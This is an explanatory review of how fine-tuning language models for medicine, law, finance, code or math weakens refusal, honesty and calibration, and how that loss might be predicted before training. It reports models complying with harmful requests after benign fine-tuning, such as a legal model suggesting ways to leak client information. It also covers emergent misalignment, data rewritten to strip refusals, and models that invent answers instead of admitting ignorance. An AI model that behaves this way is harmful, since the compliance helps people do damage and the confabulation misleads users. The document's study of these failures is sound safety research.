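# Predicting when domain specialization of a language model degrades its safety behaviors

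## What would it mean to predict safety loss before training?

An organization that wants a language model for medicine, law or finance usually takes a general model that already follows instructions and trains it further on material from its own field, rather than building one from scratch. This further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken behaviors that the model's developer trained in earlier, such as refusing to help with a crime, even when the new material contains nothing harmful. Predicting safety loss means estimating that weakening before fine-tuning begins.

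In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. The share of harmful test prompts that the model answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

A developer can discover a loss of safety by training the model and then testing it, so a forecast has to offer something that test does not. A forecast is useful partly because developers may often not run the test. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, suspect that most well-intentioned developers do not know their fine-tuned model has become less safe. A forecast also comes before training, when a developer can still swap the corpus, drop some examples or change the settings without having to train a second time.

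### How a model gets its safety behaviors, and how specialization touches them

In pretraining, a developer trains the network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large collection of text. The resulting model has learned a great deal, including harmful knowledge, and has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. In alignment training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, some of them refusals, and then usually on comparisons between better and worse answers. The examples from this stage are the alignment data. In the last stage, specialization, the same developer or, often, a different organization trains the aligned model on a specialization corpus of domain text or question-answer pairs.

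The usual method for that last stage is supervised fine-tuning. It adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a question from the corpus $D$, $y$ is the answer given there, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Each training step takes a handful of examples and moves the weights a little in the direction that makes their answers more probable. The learning rate sets how far. No term in this loss rewards keeping a refusal. If the corpus has no harmful requests in it, the model's replies to harmful requests change only as a side effect, and it is this side effect that a forecaster has to foresee.

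Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used LoRA to specialize three small models for healthcare, law and finance, training only 0.24% to 0.41% of their parameters. Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on raw domain text, such as journal articles or court opinions. Supervised fine-tuning often follows.

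### Refusal, honesty and calibration

Refusal means declining a harmful request. The harm can be a fairly subtle breach of ethics. For example, *TRIDENT* (2025), a set of tests for finance, medicine and law, includes medical items about withholding test results. The standard measure of refusal is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. Despite the name, the prompts are often plain requests with no trick.

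Measuring safety loss requires a way to decide whether a reply counts as an answer. Fraser and colleagues gave each model 440 unsafe instructions from SORRY-Bench and used a second language model, trained on 2,640 hand-labeled replies, to classify whether each reply gave substantial help. Paramkusham searched the first 600 characters of each reply for any of 24 phrases such as "I cannot". These methods can give different results. Some models in *TRIDENT* first declined to give unethical legal advice and then listed tactics that would serve the same purpose. A phrase search counts such a reply as a refusal, but a judge model may well not.

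An honest model asserts only what it has grounds to believe and admits when it doesn't know. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits honesty into self-knowledge (telling apart what the model knows and does not know) and faithful expression of that knowledge. The paper tests honesty with questions that have no answer. If asked, to invent an example, "At what age do children grow their third kidney?", an honest model rejects the premise. The paper reports two scores. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. The refusal gap is the rate of declining unanswerable questions minus the rate of declining answerable ones. Both scores are needed because F1 alone can miss a model that treats the two kinds of question almost alike. One repair method in the comparison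 reached an F1 of 67% on false-premise questions with a refusal gap of only 2.3 points.

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models state a confidence from 0 to 100 and compared it with correctness using the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Suppose a model picks a drug in a multiple-choice question and states a confidence of 80. The squared difference is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the choice is right and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it is wrong. Researchers can also compute a confidence score instead of asking the model for one. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares twelve such scores. The best-calibrated one can change from one pass over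 the training data to the next, so a forecast about calibration has to specify which score it covers.

### The problem stated

Let $M$ be the aligned model, $D$ the specialization corpus, $R$ the training recipe (method, learning rate, number of examples, number of passes) and $B$ a behavior with a test score $S_B$. Training turns $M$ into $M'$. The quantity to predict is

$$\Delta_B = S_B(M') - S_B(M).$$

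A forecaster may use $M$, $D$, $R$ and $B$, but nothing learned from $M'$. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different scores, so the target is, strictly speaking, a distribution of $\Delta_B$ rather than one number.

A forecast of safety loss has to account for the training method as well as the corpus $D$. Guo and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. Its ASR was 75.4% after full fine-tuning but 2.4% after LoRA, which was lower than before training. With 5,000 examples, LoRA gave 44.8%. A measure computed from $D$ alone, such as the divergence between the corpus and the alignment data, would give the same forecast for both 100-example runs.

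Whether specialization raises or lowers a safety score also depends on the model. In Paramkusham's experiments, fine-tuning on finance data lowered Google's Gemma-2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but slightly raised Llama 3.2 1B's. Refusal can also increase or decrease. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that the medical model UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than theirs.

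"Refusal" is still too loose a label for $B$, because a forecast for general harmful prompts may not hold for domain-specific ones, or vice versa. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, measured attack success rate (ASR) on general harmful prompts and separately on medical, legal and financial ones.

### Four tasks under one name

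Studies that speak of predicting safety loss attempt at least four different things.

One kind of prediction is whether fine-tuning will cause any damage at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has a forecaster take a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, and give the probability that fine-tuning will increase that failure mode. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. That margin suits the paper's interest in flawed training data, but it is awkward for ordinary specialization because it discounts the drift we want to predict. A "no" on the benchmark therefore does not mean that a harmless medical corpus leaves refusal intact.

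Another task is to predict how much damage training will do. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) forecast a rate of unsafe answers by feeding a summary of the corpus into the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. A third task is to predict which of several candidate corpora will do the most damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) has the kind of data this needs. It fine-tunes the same two models separately on grade-school mathematics, movie-review sentiment and code, and the attack success rate rises each time.

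A method can do well at one of these and badly at the next. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on four corpora with Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba that gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time before training:

| Corpus | Forecast (% unsafe) | After training (% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, some on safety topics | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Instructions, none on safety topics | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 |
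| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The forecast correctly predicts an increase for all four corpora, but so would always predicting an increase. In the first row, it predicts a rise of 6.5 points, nearly six times the actual rise of 1.1. It also ranks the corpora poorly. Secure code did the most damage but is third in the forecast, and the rank correlation across the four corpora is −0.6. Four corpora is a small sample, but a developer who used these forecasts to choose one would have chosen badly.

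The remaining task is to identify which examples in a corpus cause the safety loss. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless examples by estimated risk, then trains one model on the 1,000 riskiest and another on the 1,000 least risky. On several tests, the second model was safer after training than before. But even an informative ranking doesn't establish whether the corpus as a whole is safe. When Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier ranking method rated least dangerous, the attack success rate (ASR) was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

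### Prediction and explanation

A number is a prediction only if the forecaster fixes it before anyone trains the target model on the corpus. The forecaster may learn from other models and corpora, read the target corpus, or run the target model on it before that training. A trial run, meaning a short or small fine-tuning run made only to see what happens to safety behaviors, is a borderline case because it replaces part of the forecast with a measurement.

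In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) both explain and predict safety loss, using similar gradient-based methods. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which a step on that example would push the weights. They first studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can appear after training on narrow, flawed examples. They collected harmful answers from models that other researchers had trained on insecure code, and found that the gradients of the insecure code were more similar to the gradients of those answers than the gradients of matched secure code were. This comparison helps explain the misbehavior, but it could not have been made before training because the harmful answers did not yet exist. They then scored 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning dataset against unsafe answers from an independent source, removed the 20% that matched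 best, and trained models on the rest. Because the ranking was made before training, it is a prediction, and the safety of the resulting models is a fair test of it.

It is harder to say whether the method of Wang and colleagues predicts safety loss before training. A parameter controls how strongly the method injects the corpus summary, and they report the best result over values from 0 to 8. If "best" means closest to what the trained model did, the forecast relies on knowing the outcome. A developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which value to use.

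### Scoring a forecast

As an example with invented figures, suppose a hospital group has five candidate corpora for training one model with a fixed recipe. Before training, a forecaster estimates the probability that each corpus will cause damage, defined as a rise of at least 10 points in attack success rate (ASR). The group then trains a separate copy of the model on each corpus to check the forecasts.

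| Corpus | Forecast probability | Actual rise in ASR (points) | Damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 0.8 | 30 | yes |
| Consent forms | 0.6 | 2 | no |
| Billing questions | 0.5 | 14 | yes |
| Dosage arithmetic | 0.3 | 4 | no |
| Drug leaflets | 0.1 | 0 | no |

Correlation measures how closely the forecasts and the actual rises follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation, and here it is 0.78. Because it depends on the size of each rise, a single extreme corpus can dominate it.

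AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random damaging case above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. It does not measure the size of the safety loss. The two damaging corpora and three harmless ones form six pairs. The forecaster wrongly ranks billing questions below consent forms but orders the other five pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The Brier score, used above for a model's confidence in its own answers, also applies to a forecaster's probabilities. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and their mean is 0.15. Somebody who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Halving all five of the forecaster's probabilities would leave the correlation and the AUROC unchanged but raise the Brier score to 0.21. The order of the forecasts is enough for choosing between corpora, but deciding whether to train at all requires well-calibrated probabilities,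 meaning ones that match how often the predicted outcome occurs.

All of these figures should be compared with the base rate. About 22% of the cases in Chen and colleagues' test set were damaging, so a forecaster who always says "no damage" is right 78% of the time without examining any case. One who always answers 0.22 has an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.17. Probabilities with a Brier score above 0.17 on that test are less useful than the base rate alone.

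## How much does refusal weaken after harmless specialization?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the early evidence that later studies cite, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They trained Llama-2 7B Chat, an early open model from Meta, for one pass on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly, both public sets of instructions and answers. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) report that the model complied with none of the harmful instructions before fine-tuning, 16.1% of them after training on Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly.

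Alpaca and Dolly are general datasets, but researchers have since tested data closer to what a hospital, bank or software company would use. In those tests, refusal sometimes weakened greatly, sometimes stayed the same and sometimes strengthened.

### Medicine

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) proposes a training method that protects refusal and compares it with plain LoRA, which represents a developer who takes no precautions. After plain LoRA training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate (ASR) of 35% on AdvBench, 33% on DirectHarm4 and 38% on JailbreakBench. All three are sets of harmful requests, and JailbreakBench uses the most adversarial wording. The paper gives only one starting ASR for this model, 7%, in a training curve that doesn't name its test, so the rise was probably about 30 points.

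The protected version of the same model had an ASR of 4% to 5.2% and answered 77.5% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 79.2% for plain LoRA. Most of the loss in refusal was therefore unnecessary for learning medicine.

By contrast, a broader but less controlled comparison found no significant average difference in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* pairs 14 released medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controls a simulated hospital robot and receives 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. A judge model decides whether each response violates the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. Seven of the 14 medical models had a lower violation rate than their counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower on average, which is well within chance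 (p = 0.45). Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

This is weak evidence that medical training is harmless. Many of these models had few refusals to lose, since the 17 Llama-family models in the benchmark violated the principles 80.7% of the time on average, and every one exceeded 60%. The medical models also come from different developers, who chose their own data and recipes and may have added safety training, so comparing the pairs cannot separate these influences. The pairs do show that even the direction of the change can't be predicted just from knowing that a corpus is medical.

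### Law and finance

*TRIDENT* tests specialized models on requests that their own users might make. It has 2,635 harmful prompts (911 for finance, 887 for law and 837 for medicine), and each one breaks a rule in a professional code, such as a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. General models answered all the prompts, while specialized models answered only those for their own field. Each of the 19 models answered its prompts three times, and two judge models scored the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

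The legal models DISC-LawLLM and Saul-7B-Instruct and the financial model FS-LLaMA were among the least safe. They often complied when a request resembled ordinary business in their field. The legal models, for example, tended to treat an unethical request as a difficult client's question and offer a litigation strategy. When asked how to leak client information to the press without getting caught, DISC-LawLLM suggested encrypted messaging apps or anonymous email. AdaptLLM-Finance-7B and MedAlpaca were safer without being overcautious, since all the specialized models declined fewer than 1% of harmless questions from their fields.

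*TRIDENT*, however, compares the specialized models with general ones such as GPT-4o, not with the models they were trained from, so its scores don't show how much refusal weakened. A legal model that scores badly may have had little refusal training before it was specialized. Some open general models, including Mixtral, also gave weak refusals. Paramkusham's experiments do compare small models before and after specialization in law and finance.

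### Mathematics and code

Researchers have used GSM8K, about 7,500 grade-school math problems with worked solutions, more than any professional corpus. Their results disagree sharply.

Asif and Amiri found a large loss of refusal after plain LoRA training on GSM8K, an ordinary math dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then had an attack success rate (ASR) of 36% on AdvBench, 34% on DirectHarm4 and 39% on JailbreakBench, and Gemma-2-2B had 42%, 39% and 46%. Training the same two models on ten harmful examples, a small deliberate attack, gave an ASR of about 71% and 72% on AdvBench, so the math training produced at least half the ASR of the attack on that benchmark.

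The Llama results for mathematics are almost the same as those for medicine and close to those for OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset (37%, 34.5% and 39.5%). On AdvBench, the results for all three corpora are within one point of 36%. In this experiment, the results depended more on the test prompts than on the corpus.

*Unforgotten Safety* fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on safety examples and then trained them on GSM8K math problems, after which ASR rose. This safety training was probably lighter than a commercial developer's, so the result may overstate the risk for a released chat model.

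In other experiments, safety mostly recovered as training continued. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models from the Llama and Qwen families on five harmless datasets, including GSM8K. After each of five passes over a dataset, they measured the rate of harmful answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. That rate generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. By the end, the two 8B models were about as safe as before training. Qwen 4B, which began with a high rate of harmful answers, was safer, and only Llama 1B was less safe on average.

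Task accuracy was generally highest after the last pass, so a developer who keeps the most accurate version would tend to keep one of the safer ones. A study that stops after one pass may measure the safety loss near its worst.

There is less evidence on code. *Unforgotten Safety* reports a rise, again in self-aligned models, and Wang and colleagues measured a 7.1-point rise after training on secure code.

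### When harmless data did no damage

Eiras and colleagues found that refusal did not weaken after training on GSM8K or on six other datasets whose answers can be checked. Those six contain multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions and sentence completions. All seven datasets have between about 5,000 and 100,000 examples. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B Chat for one pass on each, using LoRA. The attack success rate (ASR) on the Harmful Instructions test was 0% before training and 0% after every dataset. On the Harmful Questions test, it fell from 19% to between 14% and 18%. Accuracy rose from 19% to 30% on GSM8K and from 27% to 94% on the sentence-completion set HellaSwag, so the model did learn its tasks. ASR also stayed at or near zero for Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5, which the researchers trained on only one of the datasets.

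Zeros like these need checking because a model that has lost the ability to answer properly can look safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes answered safety prompts with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labeled many of these replies unsafe although they contained nothing that would help someone commit a crime. A judge with the opposite bias would count them as refusals. But this probably does not explain the zeros Eiras and colleagues found, because their models still gave harmful answers to at least 14% of the Harmful Questions, which they could hardly have done with single-letter replies.

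ASR after training on GSM8K was 36% in one study and 0% in the other, even though their test prompts, AdvBench and Harmful Instructions, come from the same 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. The choice of test prompts therefore does not explain this disagreement either. The difference could come from the format of the training examples, the model, the strength of the training, or something else.

Eiras and colleagues favor dataset format as the explanation for why some harmless datasets weaken refusal more than others. In their view, training on a dataset like Alpaca leads a model to put following instructions ahead of safety, while training on a multiple-choice dataset, which is structured differently, need not. To test this, they had another language model rewrite each question as a command and each answer as a full sentence, then trained on 1% of each rewritten dataset. The attack success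 rate on Harmful Instructions rose from 0% to 64.4% for PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks), 39.0% for WinoGrande (sentence completion) and 13.1% for MMLU (multiple choice).

For PIQA, 1% is about 160 examples, and these did far more damage than a hundred times as much of the same material in another format. The paper presents this rewriting as something a malicious user might do, but a developer who writes a corpus as instructions with full-sentence answers produces much the same data without meaning any harm.

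Format does not clearly explain the GSM8K result, though. The rewritten version raised ASR to only 2.1%, compared with the 36% that Asif and Amiri found. One percent of GSM8K is about 75 examples, which may have been too few.

Before specialization, Llama-2 7B Chat refused 78% of a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. A model this cautious can lose much of its caution before it starts to answer harmful requests. But the same model refused fewer harmful requests after Qi and colleagues trained it on Alpaca, so its caution did not protect it from every harmless dataset.

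**Strength of training.** Eiras and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, copied from Qi and colleagues, although LoRA can benefit from higher rates than full fine-tuning. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used LoRA at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and multiplied its updates by eight. After one pass over 1,000 harmless English examples, the attack success rate (ASR) for Gemma-3 1B rose from 30.2% to 65.5%. When they multiplied the updates by two instead, it rose only to 44.1%.

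No experiment here varies all three while holding the rest fixed, so the GSM8K disagreement remains unresolved. I think the 36-point gap is too large to attribute to a single judge or an unlucky run.

### One corpus in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues also varied the language of the corpus while keeping its content nearly constant. They generated 1,000 general questions and answers in English, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, all between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They tested each resulting model on the SORRY-Bench prompts, once in English and once in the language it was fine-tuned in.

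The results depended on the combination of model, training language and test language. Gemma-3 1B became much less safe after training in any language except Irish. Both Llama models answered more harmful prompts in English, whichever language they were trained in. But after training in Hindi, Llama-3.2 1B became less safe in English (from 34.5% to 50.5%) and safer in Hindi (from 23.0% to 13.7%).

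Training Gemma-3 4B in English barely changed its behavior on the English test, and training it in other languages generally made it refuse more on that test. On the Portuguese test, however, the version trained in Portuguese answered four times as many harmful prompts as the original. A developer who tested only in English could easily have missed this increase.

General ability did not predict safety either. Among the Gemma-3 1B versions, those that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to comply with more harmful requests. For Llama-3.2 1B, compliance with harmful requests rose while the knowledge score fell. In Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, it mostly fell, but so did compliance with harmless requests, which suggests that training had damaged the model rather than made it safer.

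Hawkins and colleagues tested one simple predictor, a rating from 0 to 5 of how much material exists online in each language. When they tested models in their training language, ASR rose more for languages with more online material. The rank correlation was 0.84 for Llama-3.2 1B and 0.70 for Gemma-3 1B. It was not statistically significant for the other four models, or for any model on the English test. Each correlation is based on nine languages, and reviewers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language.

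### The variation a predictor must explain

The table lists results with a known starting point. Eiras and colleagues, Asif and Amiri, and Hawkins and colleagues all used LoRA. The studies used different tests and judges, so the changes are easier to compare within a study than across studies.

| Corpus | Model | Test | Before (% unsafe) | After (% unsafe) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 100 examples, full fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 6.2 | 75.4 | Guo and colleagues |
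| Alpaca, 100 examples, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 6.2 | 2.4 | Guo and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Llama-2 7B Chat | Harmful Instructions | 0 | 0 | Eiras and colleagues |
| PIQA, usual format | Llama-2 7B Chat | Harmful Instructions | 0 | 0 | Eiras and colleagues |
| PIQA, 1% rewritten as instructions | Llama-2 7B Chat | Harmful Instructions | 0 | 64.4 | Eiras and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 7 (test not named) | 36.0 | Asif and Amiri |
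| MedQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 7 (test not named) | 35.0 | Asif and Amiri |
| Secure code | Qwen3-14B | General | 40.8 | 47.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| General questions, English | Gemma-3 1B | SORRY-Bench, English | 30.2 | 65.5 | Hawkins and colleagues |
| The same questions, Hindi | Gemma-3 1B | SORRY-Bench, English | 30.2 | 76.8 | Hawkins and colleagues |
| The same questions, Hindi | Llama-3.2 1B | SORRY-Bench, Hindi | 23.0 | 13.7 | Hawkins and colleagues |
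| The same questions, Hindi | Qwen3 0.6B | SORRY-Bench, English | 83.2 | 36.5 | Hawkins and colleagues |

Training on the Hindi corpus raised Gemma's attack success rate by 46.6 points and lowered Qwen's by 46.7, with the same training recipe and the same test. A forecast based only on the corpus would be the same for both models, so it would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

Subject matter explains surprisingly little of the weakening in refusal. Asif and Amiri got nearly the same ASR from mathematics, medicine and general instructions, and Eiras and colleagues got 0% on Harmful Instructions from every dataset in its usual format. Within each study, someone who knew the model and the training recipe could have predicted the result without knowing the topic. The format and language of a corpus did make a large difference, and a measure of the distance between medical and general text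 might capture neither.

### Specializing a model more than once

An organization may specialize a model in stages, for example on general medicine and later on one hospital's records. *Unforgotten Safety* treats specialization as a continual learning problem, in which a model trains on a sequence of tasks and can forget earlier ones. Alignment is the first task and specialization is the second. The framework also covers longer sequences, but the experiments include only one specialization after alignment.

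The losses from each corpus on its own should not be added up to estimate the loss from several stages. A model that has already lost most of its refusals has few left to lose, and the Qwen 4B model that began with many harmful answers became safer with training. More training also does not always do more damage. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety recover over later passes, and Hawkins and colleagues saw stronger effects after one pass than after three. But those were repeated passes over one corpus, and a new domain might not allow the same recovery. A forecast for a second specialization should therefore start from the model's refusal rate, measured again after the first.

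## What happens to honesty and calibration?

Refusal, honesty and calibration need not weaken together. Specialization can improve one while damaging another, so a forecast for refusal may be of little use in predicting the other two.

### Three small models in healthcare, law and finance

Paramkusham measured refusal and truthfulness in the same models. The experiment's 216 runs cover three models (TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B), three fields of specialization, two versions of the data, four training methods and three random seeds. Of these runs, 54 use plain LoRA, and the other 162 add a step meant to protect safety. The healthcare corpus has 9,502 questions from medical exams and research abstracts. The legal corpus has 15,000 questions about court holdings and contract clauses, and the finance corpus has 15,000 examples of financial advice and sentiment labeling.

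The refusal test uses 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The other test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Each question comes with a list of true and false answers, and the score used here is the share of probability that a model gives to the true ones. Paramkusham calls this "factual calibration", but it measures truthfulness. It does not compare a model's confidence with how often the model is right, so a badly overconfident model could still score well.

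TinyLlama answered all 200 harmful requests before specialization, so specialization could not reduce its refusals. The other two models, Gemma and Llama, started with attack success rates (ASR) of 1.5% and 8.5%. The table shows how they changed after plain training on the unaltered data.

| Model | Field | Change in TruthfulQA (points) | Change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Healthcare | −6.9 | +10.3 |
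| Gemma-2 2B | Law | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Finance | −5.6 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Healthcare | −2.6 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Law | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | +2.1 | +2.7 |

Across both versions of the data, the attack success rate of these two models rose by 3.3 points on average. After training on law or finance, Llama became slightly more truthful but also refused slightly less. A developer who checked only TruthfulQA would have thought legal training improved Llama.

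The two scores may still be related, because healthcare data did the most damage to both of them in each model. This is a little surprising, because the healthcare corpus is the smallest of the three and consists of multiple-choice and yes-no-maybe questions, a format that did not weaken refusal in the experiments of Eiras and colleagues. With only three fields, the pattern could be a coincidence.

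The second version of the data contained misleading sentences and shuffled or altered answers, but TruthfulQA scores stayed within one point of those from the unaltered data.

None of the protective steps made the two aligned models refuse more. Merging a separately trained safety adapter into the specialized model raised ASR by only 1.3 points on average, but it lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by a further 3.8 points. Mixing in preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected for alignment training, raised ASR by 9.6 points on average and by 44.7 points for Gemma in healthcare. Most of these preferred replies are helpful answers, not refusals, and training Gemma on them alone raised its ASR from 1.5% to 24.5%. A corpus that resembles alignment data may therefore still weaken refusal.

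### Models that stop admitting ignorance

TruthfulQA does not test whether a model admits that it doesn't know an answer. To test this, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that take several steps to answer. Afterwards the model more often made up plausible answers to unanswerable questions.

The researchers then trained the damaged model on examples that include the reply "I don't know", and its honesty score rebounded sharply after 60 gradient steps. They argue that the model could hardly have relearned the limits of its knowledge so quickly, so it must have retained information about those limits and lost only the tendency to express it.

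A second experiment supports this more directly. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using only the model's internal activations. Probes worked well at every layer of the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without retraining, so fine-tuning had left the relevant activation pattern largely in place. But the unanswerable questions in this test have false premises, so a probe might partly detect their odd wording instead of the model's representation of what it can answer.

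The quick rebound is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can also raise its honesty score by declining more questions of every kind. The refusal gap helps detect this. The table averages results over five honesty tests. It includes models fine-tuned on MedMCQA (a set of medical exam questions) and a repair method that resets selected neurons to their pre-fine-tuning values and then adjusts them.

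| Corpus | Repair | F1 (%) | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 52.0 | 31.1 |
| HotpotQA | Training on "I don't know" examples | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| HotpotQA | Restoring neurons | 72.8 | 42.6 |
| MedMCQA | None | 57.2 | 34.6 |
| MedMCQA | Training on "I don't know" examples | 67.0 | 23.7 |
| MedMCQA | Restoring neurons | 73.0 | 46.2 |

In the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, training on "I don't know" examples raised F1 by almost 19 points but the refusal gap by only 2. In the model fine-tuned on MedMCQA, the same training raised F1 but reduced the refusal gap by 11 points, so the model declined more questions but was worse at choosing which ones to decline. Restoring neurons improved both F1 and the refusal gap. This fits the view that the model still had most of what it needed to be honest after fine-tuning, although the method works partly by putting old weights back.

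Shi and colleagues found that putting examples of suitable uncertainty in the prompt did not help. The average F1 of the HotpotQA model fell from 52% to about 26%.

If the loss is mainly in expression, a forecaster should consider how the answers in a corpus are written as well as its subject. If every question in the corpus gets a confident answer, the model gets no practice in declining to answer, whatever the field.

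### New facts can displace old ones

A model can also give false answers because it has lost facts it used to know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested an older suspicion that training on unfamiliar facts causes this, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination when it concerned something the model had learned in pretraining.

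They first sorted questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S model answered them correctly. They asked each question with ten different sets of example questions, each time taking the model's top answer and sampling 16 others. A fact was "Unknown" if the model never produced the right answer and "HighlyKnown" if its top answer was always right, with two categories in between. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts and tested it on other facts.

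The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy, in percent, closely followed a linear equation ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned to answer correctly so far. Suppose half the corpus is Unknown. When the model has learned only the Known half, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Once it has learned both halves, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

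The damage depends on when training stops. The Unknown examples did almost no harm when the researchers stopped at the best development-set score, after 5 to 10 passes. But when they trained on Unknown facts alone for 50 passes, accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts fell to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the early stopping point. Replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented this decline. The model then answered only 56% to 59% of test questions, but it got 61.8% of those right whether training stopped early or late.

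A forecaster can measure the share of Unknown facts before training by running the model 170 times per example. The equation, however, requires the number of Unknown facts the model has *learned*, which depends on the length and strength of training.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in newer Qwen and Llama models. The researchers trained models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

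They then tested which new facts cause the damage. They taught the model that invented places belong to real countries, varying only the places' names. One set had realistic names that mixed pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Another used random identifiers, and two more sets fell in between. Teaching the model 10,000 facts lowered its accuracy on real facts by 10.3 points with the realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 with the intermediate sets, and 2.1 with the random identifiers. With a million facts, the drop was 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the random identifiers.

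Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links an internal vector for each subject, $k$, to an output vector for its answer, $u$. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes the score of a candidate answer $y$ for an old subject by approximately

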